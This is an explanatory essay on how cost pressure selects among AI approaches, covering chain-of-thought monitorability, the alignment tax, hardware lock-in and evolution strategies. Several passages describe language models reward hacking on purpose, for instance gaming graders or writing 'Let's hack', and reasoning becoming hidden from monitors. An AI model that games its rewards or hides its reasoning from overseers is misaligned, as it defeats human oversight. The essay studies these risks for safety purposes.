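# How cost and efficiency choose between approaches to AI, and what this does to safety

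## What is being selected, and what counts as a safety trait

AI developers can often reach the same capability in more than one way, and they mostly choose the cheaper one. In September 2026 this led to a public dispute. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the performance of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model but would leave less of its "thinking" visible. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) explained that the technique was commercially appealing because it used less computing power for each prompt. It also reported OpenAI's response that it had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

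An approach, or paradigm, is a general way of building AI systems. A safety trait is a property of an approach that makes its systems easier or harder to understand, correct, oversee or keep to their intended goals. Selection by cost and efficiency happens when an approach spreads because it gives more capability per unit of money, computation, data or time, regardless of its safety traits. The biological term "selection" fits because a trait can spread along with an efficient approach without anyone wanting or noticing it.

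### Networks, training and reward

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, explains that a network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and that each connection has a strength, called a weight. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters. Engineers usually start with random values for the parameters and improve them through training. Because engineers don't write rules for the task into the parameters, a network can do something well while nobody can say how.

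The usual method of training is gradient descent. The network processes some examples, and a formula turns its mistakes into a single number, the error L. The training program then works out, for every parameter θ, the slope ∂L/∂θ, which is the rate at which the error would grow if that parameter rose a little. Every parameter moves a small step the other way:

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight with a slope of 2 falls by 0.002, and a weight with a slope of −2 rises by 0.002. Training repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

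A language model gets most of its knowledge this way. Its examples are stretches of text, and its error is high when it gave a low probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that came next. Researchers often report this error as perplexity, the exponential of the average error per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

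In reinforcement learning (RL), the system acts and receives a score, called the reward, rather than the right answer, so it has less information to learn from. Training makes the actions that scored well more likely. For language models, the reward commonly comes from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

A reward is only a stand-in for what its designers want. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) lists common examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed tests for working code. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward as written while failing at what the designers wanted. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, it used to be mostly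 accidental, with narrow systems exploring at random and stumbling on tricks that raised their reward. Recent language models often reason about how the grading works and then use such tricks on purpose, sometimes in several steps.

### Reasoning that people can read

A language model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step reasoning in one pass through its layers. For harder problems, it writes down an intermediate result, reads it back as input and continues from there. These notes are its chain of thought. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares them to the working a person jots down when solving a hard maths problem.

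Developers wanted the notes for capability, and got a safety benefit with them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why reading the notes can expose misbehaviour. The first is necessity, because a long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the text. In the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves up through the layers during a pass, and only the written text can carry it from the later layers back to the earlier ones. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even on easier tasks that don't require it. This is a weaker protection, since a change in training could remove the tendency. Necessity also doesn't guarantee that people will understand what the model writes. For that, the paper relies on the habits that models pick up from human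 text, and it cites models that wrote things like "Let's hack" when they were about to cheat.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability, the wider notion, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. The institute tracked the properties that support monitorability while testing leading models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

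The burden of keeping such a property is called the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for research in the field, defines it as the extra developer time, extra computation or lost performance that comes with building an aligned system (one that pursues the goals people intended) instead of an unaligned one. If the tax is zero, there is no reason to deploy the unaligned system. If the tax is at its maximum, the aligned system loses all its performance, and developers must choose between an unaligned system and none. The entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses, which are to find actors willing to accept the tax or to do research that reduces it.

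The tax can also be negative. When the safer system is also the better product, selection by cost favors safety even if nobody intends it to. Readable reasoning had a negative tax as long as models could reason at length only by writing notes. Once a design can reason at length without notes, the tax on readable reasoning becomes positive.

### Five safety traits

Five traits matter most in the choices that developers have made so far.

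- Legible reasoning means that a person, or another program, can follow the steps by which a system reaches its answer. A model about to fake a test result writes the plan down, and a monitor stops it.
- Legible internals means that engineers can tell from the network's own numbers what it is computing. They could find, and remove, the part of a loan-scoring network that infers an applicant's religion from a surname.
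- Resistance to reward hacking means that the system does the task even where a loophole would score as well. Faced with failing tests, a coding system repairs the program and leaves the tests alone.
- Goals that people can change after training spare them from building the system again. A route planner accepts a new destination at once, while a network trained only to drive to the station needs more training.
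- The ability to learn without dangerous trials means that the system need not cause an accident to learn how to avoid one. A car's software learns about black ice in a simulator.

Some of these traits combine several properties. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) splits legible reasoning into legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A model can do well on the first and badly on the second by writing clear notes that leave out a step the answer depended on. Changeable goals also combine more than one property. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users of AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision, often set the goal in ordinary language. In one sense, then, the goal changes with every request. It is harder to say whether a request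 also overrides the tendencies that training has left in the parameters.

The traits can also conflict. Developers can train directly on the chain of thought, rewarding valid or harmless-looking steps. Korbak and colleagues think this might make models reason more safely, but it might also make the text a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision. Because of this trade-off, they would not protect readable reasoning unconditionally. They also think the study of networks' internals needs further breakthroughs before it yields dependable tools for oversight, so it is not a ready substitute for readable reasoning.

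### What "cheaper" can mean

Cost has several parts. Computation is the amount of arithmetic in training or use. Another part is data. Sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each unit of experience, matters most where experience is slow or expensive to collect, as with robots. Wall-clock time is how long people wait, which depends on how much of the arithmetic the chips can do in parallel. Engineering effort is the skilled labour needed to get a method working and keep it working. Serving users adds a further cost for every question they ask.

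An approach can do well on one of these and badly on another. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, compared the standard transformer with two variants. The Universal Transformer runs the same layers in a loop, so it needs few parameters. The Switch Transformer has very many parameters but uses only a fraction of them on any one input. The Universal Transformer looks better than the Switch Transformer when they are ranked by quality for a given number of parameters, but worse when they are ranked by quality for a given amount of arithmetic. The claim that a looped design is "more efficient" is therefore incomplete unless the quantity is specified.

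A design can likewise save resources in serving but not in training. Reusing layers saves memory when the model is serving users, but during training the computer must store as many intermediate results as for an ordinary network of the same depth. Dehghani and colleagues cite 2019 estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that serving made up 80–90% of machine-learning workloads. Chains of thought make serving more expensive because the model computes every token of them, which gives developers a reason to want shorter ones. Korbak and colleagues fear that a training penalty on length, among other things, could make a model skip important steps in its written reasoning.

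How efficient an approach is also depends on the hardware people have, so an approach can lose because they lack hardware that suits it. Setting most of a network's weights to zero removes most of the arithmetic in theory. But Dehghani and colleagues explain that this saves much less time, because current chips take far longer to fetch numbers from memory than to multiply them.

None of this requires a company with something to sell. Dehghani and colleagues observe that a class of models which trains quickly is likely to improve faster, because researchers can try more ideas on it. People then use and refine it more, and the field may get stuck with it. This is one route to lock-in, the state in which an approach keeps its lead because so much has been built around it. University researchers made some of the field's early choices under this sort of pressure, because they wanted better results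 on the equipment they had. The University of Toronto group whose image classifier won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and set off the boom in neural networks, trained it on two consumer graphics cards. The term "commercial pressure" suits the pressure on a product's serving costs in 2026, but it describes those early choices poorly.

### Three questions for each case

One can easily claim that almost any losing approach to AI was safer and lost because it cost more. Three questions help identify which of these claims are sound.

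*Did cost decide, or did the loser also fail technically?* An approach lost on cost only if it could have done the job at some price. Figures on training cost settle this less often than they seem to. Dehghani and colleagues point out that a method that reaches a given quality twice as fast as its rival may be slower to reach a slightly higher quality, or may never reach it. They show an image network that learned faster on a short training schedule than on a long one but finished significantly worse. A losing approach has also usually had less tuning than the winner, so some of its technical failure may be due to neglect.

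*Does the trait differ between the approaches at equal capability?* Capability affects safety whatever a system's design. Rogero reports that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways, so anyone who compares a strong system with a weak one may mistake an effect of capability for an effect of the approach. It is better to compare systems built on the same foundation. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines such a pair from Google DeepMind. Gemma 4 writes one token at a time. DiffusionGemma adapts the same transformer but refines a whole block of text over repeated passes, and between passes it carries forward lists of numbers that nobody can read directly.

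Engels and colleagues measured opaque serial depth, the longest run of step-by-step computation that a system can do without passing through something a person can read. The upper bound was 608,016 for DiffusionGemma, 28.6 times the 21,235 for Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma's figure assumes the maximum of 48 passes, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16. The team then limited the information between passes to tokens that the model gave a probability above 3%. Its benchmark scores held up, and the remaining tokens were mostly guesses at the final wording or something close to it. If those intermediate states count as readable, the ratio drops to 1.1, and in direct tests the two models were about equally monitorable. However, sharing a transformer does not guarantee that they are equally capable, and the team warns that its result depends on details of this model's design. Extensive RL on outcomes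 alone might make the intermediate states much harder to read.

A new design usually comes with more data, longer training and better tuning, any of which could cause a trait that seems to come from the design. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) names two things that improve a model's ability to reason without writing anything down: lower perplexity before any further training, and some changes of architecture. A new model may therefore write out less of its reasoning because of its architecture, or only because it predicts text better. If better prediction is the cause, a rival with a conventional design will also write out less as its predictions improve.

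Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, took roughly the second view during the Astra dispute. Kahn quotes him as expecting monitoring to get harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI had an obvious interest in that answer, but the answer has some independent support. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues from collected evidence that better perplexity consistently brings more unwritten reasoning, and that architecture can increase it further. Separating the effects of perplexity and architecture would require training two models on the same data to the same perplexity, changing only the architecture. Only a few developers could run that experiment at the scale of the leading models, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the shortage of public information about how developers build their systems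 as the main gap in the evidence.

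## How cost decides which approach wins

An approach to AI usually wins by building on a small initial advantage on the computers that researchers already have. Dehghani and colleagues observed that cheap experiments speed up improvement. Meanwhile, programmers write tools for the approach and students learn to use them. When enough companies depend on it, chip makers design hardware around it. A rival approach then has to compete with these accumulated improvements, tools, skills and chips, and even trying it out becomes expensive.

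### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) examines how this process begins. Hooker says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it fits the hardware and software of its day, even if another idea is better. The main example is the neural network. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, which calculates the slopes that gradient descent needs. But deep networks, those with many layers, were not widely accepted until decades later.

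Hooker blames much of the delay on processors. Neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers, called matrices. A general-purpose processor (CPU) can carry out almost any instructions, but it does so one after another, and it moved data to and from memory too slowly for deep networks. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, do many simple calculations at once, and researchers began to train networks on them in the 2000s. Hooker gives the example of recognising cats in images, for which a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 and another team used two CPU cores and four GPUs a year later.

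Symbolic AI dominated the field for much of the wait. Its programmers wrote down knowledge and rules by hand, whereas a neural network would have had to learn them. The two main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited that work well, and so did most of the special AI computers of the 1980s. People who wanted to build neural networks mostly had to use lower-level languages.

This history supports Hooker's claim that tools can hold back a good idea. It also limits the claim, because symbolic AI had better tools, trained staff and the hardware, and still lost its lead. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. People could read symbolic AI's rules, so the field gave up much of that legibility when it switched to another approach.

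Specialised chips make it more expensive to pursue unusual approaches to AI. By Hooker's figures from 2020, a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and it made economic sense only if people would use it for more than three years. Chip makers therefore concentrated on models that companies already sold. This hurt capsule networks, an image-recognition design that its inventors hoped would cope better with rotated objects. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs (Google's own AI chips), because the manufacturers had tuned both for matrix multiplication.

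In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how well machine-learning software moves between chips. They sampled more than 60 functions from each of three popular libraries and tested each one on a GPU and on a TPU. In PyTorch, 8% of the functions failed at least one test on the GPU, and 44% did on the TPU. In TensorFlow, 22% failed at least one on the GPU. Many functions that did run were much slower on the TPU, where 81.4% of the PyTorch functions took more than ten times as long as on the GPU. One sorting function went from 0.157 to 948 milliseconds. The most popular functions were no more portable than the rest.

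The third library, JAX, shows that this isn't inevitable. Its developers designed it with TPUs in mind from the start, and it failed on only 3% of functions on the TPU and 2% on the GPU. Mince and colleagues timed single functions rather than whole programs, so fixed start-up time may explain some of the most extreme slowdowns. Engineers who move a real system would rewrite its slow parts, and AI coding tools have probably made that easier since 2023. But a researcher with an unusual idea has to do the rewriting before finding out whether the idea works.

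*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's argument to current AI, warning that chips optimised for transformers could lead the field to neglect text diffusion, the method DiffusionGemma uses. But DiffusionGemma is itself an adapted transformer, so a new approach can avoid part of the cost of entry if it can reuse parts of the dominant one.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, saw much less room for luck in the same history. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which exploit computation win in the long run, and by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if they will always have the same amount of computation, so they build human knowledge into their systems. This helps for the length of a project but matters less as computers improve. One of Sutton's examples is chess, where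 programs that searched through huge numbers of positions beat programs built around a human understanding of the game.

Hooker and Sutton disagree about whether different hardware would have changed which approaches won. On Hooker's account, suitable chips might have let some of the losing approaches succeed, but on Sutton's, an approach that gains little from extra computation will lose on any chip once computation is plentiful. This matters for safety because building chips to revive a more legible approach can work only if Hooker is right about that approach.

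One way to tell the two explanations apart is to check whether the winner's advantage grows with scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on what has made language models more efficient, reports that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, did grow with scale, which favours Sutton's explanation. However, researchers could reach those scales partly because the transformer suits graphics chips so well, so hardware helped to reveal the advantage even if it didn't create it. Most winning approaches have both scaled well and suited the hardware, so the two explanations are hard to separate in practice.

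### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out when a small lead becomes irreversible. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, considered two technologies, A and B, that both improve as more people adopt them. Users arrive one at a time, and each picks whichever technology is worth more at that moment. For a user who naturally prefers A, the values are:

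value of A = a + r · n_A

value of B = b + r · n_B

Here a and b are what the technologies are worth to this user before anyone has adopted them, with a greater than b. The numbers of earlier adopters are n_A and n_B, and r is the gain from each one. The user picks B when b + r · n_B is greater than a + r · n_A, which is the same as:

n_B − n_A > (a − b) / r

Suppose a is 10, b is 8 and r is 0.1. The user prefers A by 2 points, so B has to lead by more than 2 / 0.1 = 20 adopters before this user picks it. If 100 people have chosen A and 121 have chosen B, then A is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and B is worth 8 + 12.1 = 20.1, so the user picks B.

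Now suppose that half of all users are like this, and that the other half prefer B by 3 points. With the same r, the second group will switch to A once A leads by more than 30. While the lead stays within these limits, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead moves up or down by one depending on who happens to arrive next. Eventually the lead crosses a limit. Everyone then chooses the leading technology, so its lead keeps growing and the other never recovers. B locks in with a lead of 21 and A with a lead of 31, so A wins with probability 21 / (21 + 31), or about 40%, even though B's supporters have the stronger preference.

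An inferior technology can also win without any luck. Arthur's 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, points out that this can happen when all users are alike but the technologies improve at different rates. For example, A might be worth 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B might be worth 8 plus 0.3 for each. The first user picks A, which makes A more valuable to the second, and so on. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20. B would be worth 38 if those users had all chosen it, but it is still worth 8 because none did. A subsidy of just over 2 points would have brought in the first user of B at the start, but it would now take more than 12.

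Choosing between AI approaches is more like the second example than the first. Researchers mostly agree on which method gives the best results this year, and each has reason to use it, even if a neglected method would improve faster with the same attention. In the model, lock-in should not happen under either of two conditions. If the gains from adoption level off, both technologies can survive. If a technology becomes more expensive as it becomes popular, as hydroelectric power does when good dam sites run out, the two will share the market.

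Lock-in also depends on who benefits from earlier adoption. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of a railway gauge, which is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. Shared software libraries have a similar effect in AI. By contrast, a technique that helps any kind of neural network gives no approach an advantage over the others.

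### Nuclear reactors and the case against lock-in

The economist Robin Cowan applied Arthur's ideas to nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons, dominate the industry. Cowan traced their lead to the US Navy, which wanted a compact reactor for submarines. American companies gained experience from the naval programme, adapted the design for power stations and sold it aggressively, with government support, while rival designs were still in development. Each new plant made the next one less risky for a buyer. Cowan argued that gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors might have been better for generating electricity if they had received the same development.

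NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water* accepts most of this account. It notes that in the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, and that the choice of light water depended largely on factors outside the technology. Pressurised-water reactors, the main light-water type, also dominate among plants now under construction.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that proven cases of lock-in to an inferior technology are rare. Their best-known target was the QWERTY keyboard story. Arthur's working paper repeats the claim that the rival Dvorak layout is 35% faster. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found that the evidence for Dvorak was weak, and that some of it probably came from studies in which Dvorak himself was involved. They later argued that lock-in is an economic failure only if people could have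 known at the time that another option was better, and if switching would have been worth the cost. They also argued that anyone who owns a better technology can profit by helping buyers switch, for example with low introductory prices.

This objection doesn't undermine Cowan's history of how light water reactors got their lead. The claim that another reactor would have been better is much weaker, because nobody built enough of the alternatives to find out. Most claims about AI approaches that lost have the same problem. Supporters can show that these approaches got less money and attention, but rarely that the approaches would have caught up.

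Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about owners is less convincing for safety traits. They were right that Arthur's model often fails to match reality when it assumes that nobody owns or promotes the competing technologies. But an owner will pay to overcome a rival's lead only if customers will pay for what makes the owner's technology better. Customers will pay for a faster keyboard, but they may not pay much for an AI system that is easier for outsiders to monitor, since most of the benefit goes to other people. An approach can therefore be the efficient choice for everyone who buys it, without the kind of lock-in Liebowitz and Margolis doubted, and still be the less safe one.

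### Turning a cost into a delay

If a safer approach costs more, it helps to know how far behind it would put a developer. Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the computation needed to reach any given capability. Suppose that the amount falls by a factor of g every year, and that the safer approach always needs k times as much as the cheaper one. A developer using the cheaper approach reaches some capability today with a computing budget C. The safer approach would need k · C today and k · C / g^t after t years. It comes within the same budget when g^t equals k, so the delay in years is:

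t = ln(k) / ln(g)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) provides a value for g. It puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same tests, then separates the effect of better software from that of more computation. According to Epoch AI's summary, developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability. With g = 6, an approach that needs twice as much computation is ln(2) / ln(6) = 0.39 years behind, or about five months. One that needs ten times as much is about 15 months behind.

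Estimates of g vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier paper by Ho and colleagues that found a factor of about 3 for 2012–2023, counting only pretraining (the text-prediction stage of training). Its own estimate for 2023–2025, which includes the later stages, is between 16 and 60.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Delay if twice as expensive | Delay if ten times as expensive |
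|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| 16 | 3.0 months | 10 months |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 6.7 months |

The highest estimates measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model's capability falls. This is the right measure here, because the safer approach has to match what the cheaper one has already done. But a reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* on the forum LessWrong objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for most of the result. Their developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computation, so later models could match them with much less. If the first model to reach a capability was already efficient, catching up will take longer, and a value nearer to 6 is more plausible.

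Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. He also says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates have typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion of these figures, one participant reports that they include reinforcement learning. Another points out that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

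This suggests that 6 is more likely to be too low than too high. Outside estimates of g depend on outside estimates of training computation. If those were too high by the same factor for every model, the yearly trend would stay the same, but if they were too high by a larger factor for recent models, the real improvement has been faster. For example, if the overestimate grew threefold over two years, the true value of g would be 6 × √3, or about 10, and the delay for a tenfold cost would fall from 15 months to 12.

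The rate may also be rising. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, though part of that growth comes from using more computation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's own research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports METR's estimate that research there has sped up over the past year and that AI caused 80% of the increase, but argues that AI's share is below half after accounting for the growth in computing power for experiments.

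### When the delay is longer or shorter

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that both approaches improve at the same rate. Developers put most of their researchers and experiments into the approach they already use, so a neglected one will normally improve more slowly. Suppose the cheaper approach improves sixfold a year and the safer one threefold. A twofold difference in cost becomes fourfold after one year and eightfold after two, and the delay grows from about eight months to 15 and then 23. The neglected approach can also improve faster than the other, if it still has easy improvements left to find.

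How serious this is depends on where the improvements come from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better models and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. A safer approach that learns from the same text could use the better data too, and would keep up with most of the progress even if nobody worked on its design. An approach that learns in some other way, such as by trial and error in a simulator, would benefit much less. Patel and Han's experiments used at most 10^19 operations each, which is tiny by current standards, and the balance may be different in large models.

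The cost ratio k can also change with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Davidson's made-up example is a technique that makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times more efficient at 10^25. A developer who tested a safer alternative at the smaller scale would think it needed only 10% more compute, but at the larger scale it would need four times as much. Small experiments can therefore make a large alignment tax look negligible.

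Growing budgets shorten the delay. If a developer's training budget grows h-fold a year, the delay becomes ln(k) / ln(g · h). Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending grows threefold a year. With g = 6 and h = 4, a tenfold cost means a delay of about nine months instead of 15. Nine months is probably too short, since companies also spend their compute budgets on experiments and on serving users, and the budget for training a single model may grow more slowly than the total.

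A short delay can still be a serious commercial disadvantage. A developer whose approach costs twice as much to train can match its rival's capability on the same budget five months later, but by then the rival will have a more capable system. If the safer approach also costs twice as much to run, customers will always find it twice as expensive. The delay is most useful for judging an agreement to wait, or a rule that applies to every developer, because then nobody loses customers by choosing the safer approach.

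## Gradient descent against evolutionary search

Nearly every developer uses gradient descent as the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's parameters during training. An older method makes random changes to the parameters and moves towards the ones that score well. Since 2025, researchers have got one version of it, evolution strategies (ES), to work on language models with billions of parameters. Some report that ES also makes models less prone to reward hacking. If they are right, the field gave up a safety advantage when it settled on the more efficient optimiser.

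### How the two methods work

Gradient descent needs the slope of the error for every parameter. Backpropagation gets all the slopes from one run forwards through the network and one run backwards. The backward run takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so an update takes about as much as three forward runs, however many parameters there are. Without backpropagation, one could nudge each parameter in turn and run the network again to see how the error changes, but a network with seven billion parameters would then need seven billion extra runs for a single update.

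Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output. Take a tiny network that turns an input x into h = w₁x and then into an output y = w₂h. The error is L = (y − t)², where t is the right answer. Let x = 2, t = 2, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3. Going forwards, h = 1, y = 3 and L = 1. Going backwards:

∂L/∂y = 2(y − t) = 2

∂L/∂w₂ = ∂L/∂y · h = 2 · 1 = 2

∂L/∂h = ∂L/∂y · w₂ = 2 · 3 = 6

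∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂h · x = 6 · 2 = 12

The backward run saves computation by reusing earlier results, such as ∂L/∂y, instead of starting again for each weight. It needs more memory, because the computer has to keep h and every other intermediate value until the backward run reaches it. With a learning rate of 0.01, w₁ falls to 0.38 and w₂ to 2.98, and the error drops from 1 to 0.07.

ES never calculates a slope. It makes N copies of the network and adds random noise εᵢ, scaled by a small number σ, to the parameters of each copy. Each copy then earns a reward Rᵢ. The update moves the original parameters θ towards the noise that went with high rewards:

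θ ← θ + α · (1/Nσ) Σ Rᵢεᵢ

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose the reward is minus the error, σ is 0.1 and there are four copies of the same tiny network. Real noise comes from a bell curve, but this example uses values of 1 and −1 to make the arithmetic easier.

| Noise (ε) | w₁ | w₂ | Output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3.72 | −2.958 |
| (1, −1) | 0.6 | 2.9 | 3.48 | −2.190 |
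| (−1, 1) | 0.4 | 3.1 | 2.48 | −0.230 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.32 | −0.102 |

For w₁, the sum of reward times noise is −2.958 − 2.190 + 0.230 + 0.102 = −4.816. Dividing by Nσ = 0.4 gives −12.04. For w₂, the same steps give −2.24. These ES estimates, found by trial and error, are close to the true slopes of the reward, −12 and −2. A step with α = 0.01 again cuts the error to about 0.07.

### Why ES looked hopeless for large networks

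Four copies were enough here because they covered both parameters evenly. Nobody could make as many copies of a large network as it has parameters, so most of each update is noise. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated the error in the estimated gradient, assuming that the reward changes linearly near the current parameters. With d parameters and N random directions, each tried forwards and backwards, the expected squared error is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the true gradient. For one weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which has about 16.8 million parameters, 30 directions would give an error about 750 times as long as the gradient.

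The method's best-known early success was on much smaller networks. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used ES to play Atari games and control simulated robots about as well as standard reinforcement learning did. ES needed more experience, but it was easy to spread over more than a thousand processor cores because each core could recreate the others' noise from a shared random seed, so the cores only had to exchange rewards. Follow-up work used networks with at most a few million parameters, and most researchers assumed that ES could not scale beyond that.

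In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies (ES) to train all the parameters of models with up to 14 billion parameters, using only 30 copies of the model per update. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. ES beat every reinforcement-learning baseline on all seven models they tried. On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, it reached 60.5% accuracy, against 43.8% for the best baseline.

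Nobody has fully explained why 30 copies are enough. Qiu and colleagues suggest that improving a trained model may depend on relatively few directions in its parameter space. Noise in the other directions would then have little effect on the reward, while the small useful part of each update would add up over hundreds of updates.

### What made ES competitive

Gradient descent has a smaller advantage over evolutionary search in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. In pretraining, the correct next token is known at every position, whereas in reinforcement learning a long response may receive only a single numerical reward.

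Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, has only these single numbers to work with. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives a reward rᵢ. GRPO compares each reward with the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their scores are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Gradient descent then makes every token in the good answers more likely and every token in the bad answers less likely, including tokens that didn't affect the result. ES uses the same rewards, but it tries small random changes to the model, whereas GRPO samples different tokens from one model.

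Evolution strategies (ES) need no backward pass, so they don't have to store gradients or the intermediate values used to compute them. This leaves more memory on each chip for generating answers. But ES adds different noise to each copy of the model, so each copy has different weights. A chip normally fetches a weight from memory once and uses it for many inputs. With ES, it must fetch a new set of weights for each copy, and it spends most of its time waiting for them.

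Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, largely solved this with a method called EGGROLL. Instead of drawing separate noise for every weight in an m × n matrix, EGGROLL draws one list of m numbers, A, and one list of n numbers, B, and multiplies every number in A by every number in B. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, each copy needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. A copy's output for an input u is then:

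u(M + σABᵀ)ᵀ = uMᵀ + σ(uB)Aᵀ

All the copies share the computation of uMᵀ, which takes the most compute, and each adds a correction that takes little. Each copy's noise has rank one, but the sum over many copies can still change the matrix in any direction. With large populations, EGGROLL trained billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES, at up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it.

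A September 2026 analysis by Kaya and Hashemi mostly supports this shortcut. At a width of 4,096, rank-one noise makes the estimate only 0.098% more variable than full noise does. But the shortcut can fail: they also constructed an artificial objective on which the average EGGROLL update moves away from the best point. Their own variant compares each copy with the average of the others, so it doesn't need to run a mirror image of every copy. Given the same time, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests and significantly worse in none. Simple ideas can evidently still improve an approach a lot when few people have worked on it.

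How well ES competes also depends on the architecture. Sarkar and colleagues ran many of their language-model tests on RWKV, a recurrent design that needs the same amount of memory however long the text is. On a single graphics processor, EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO, and it reached 35% on Countdown in the time GRPO took to reach 23%. On Qwen's transformers, the two methods performed similarly. This resembles Hooker's hardware lottery, except that the winning optimiser depends partly on the network design already in use.

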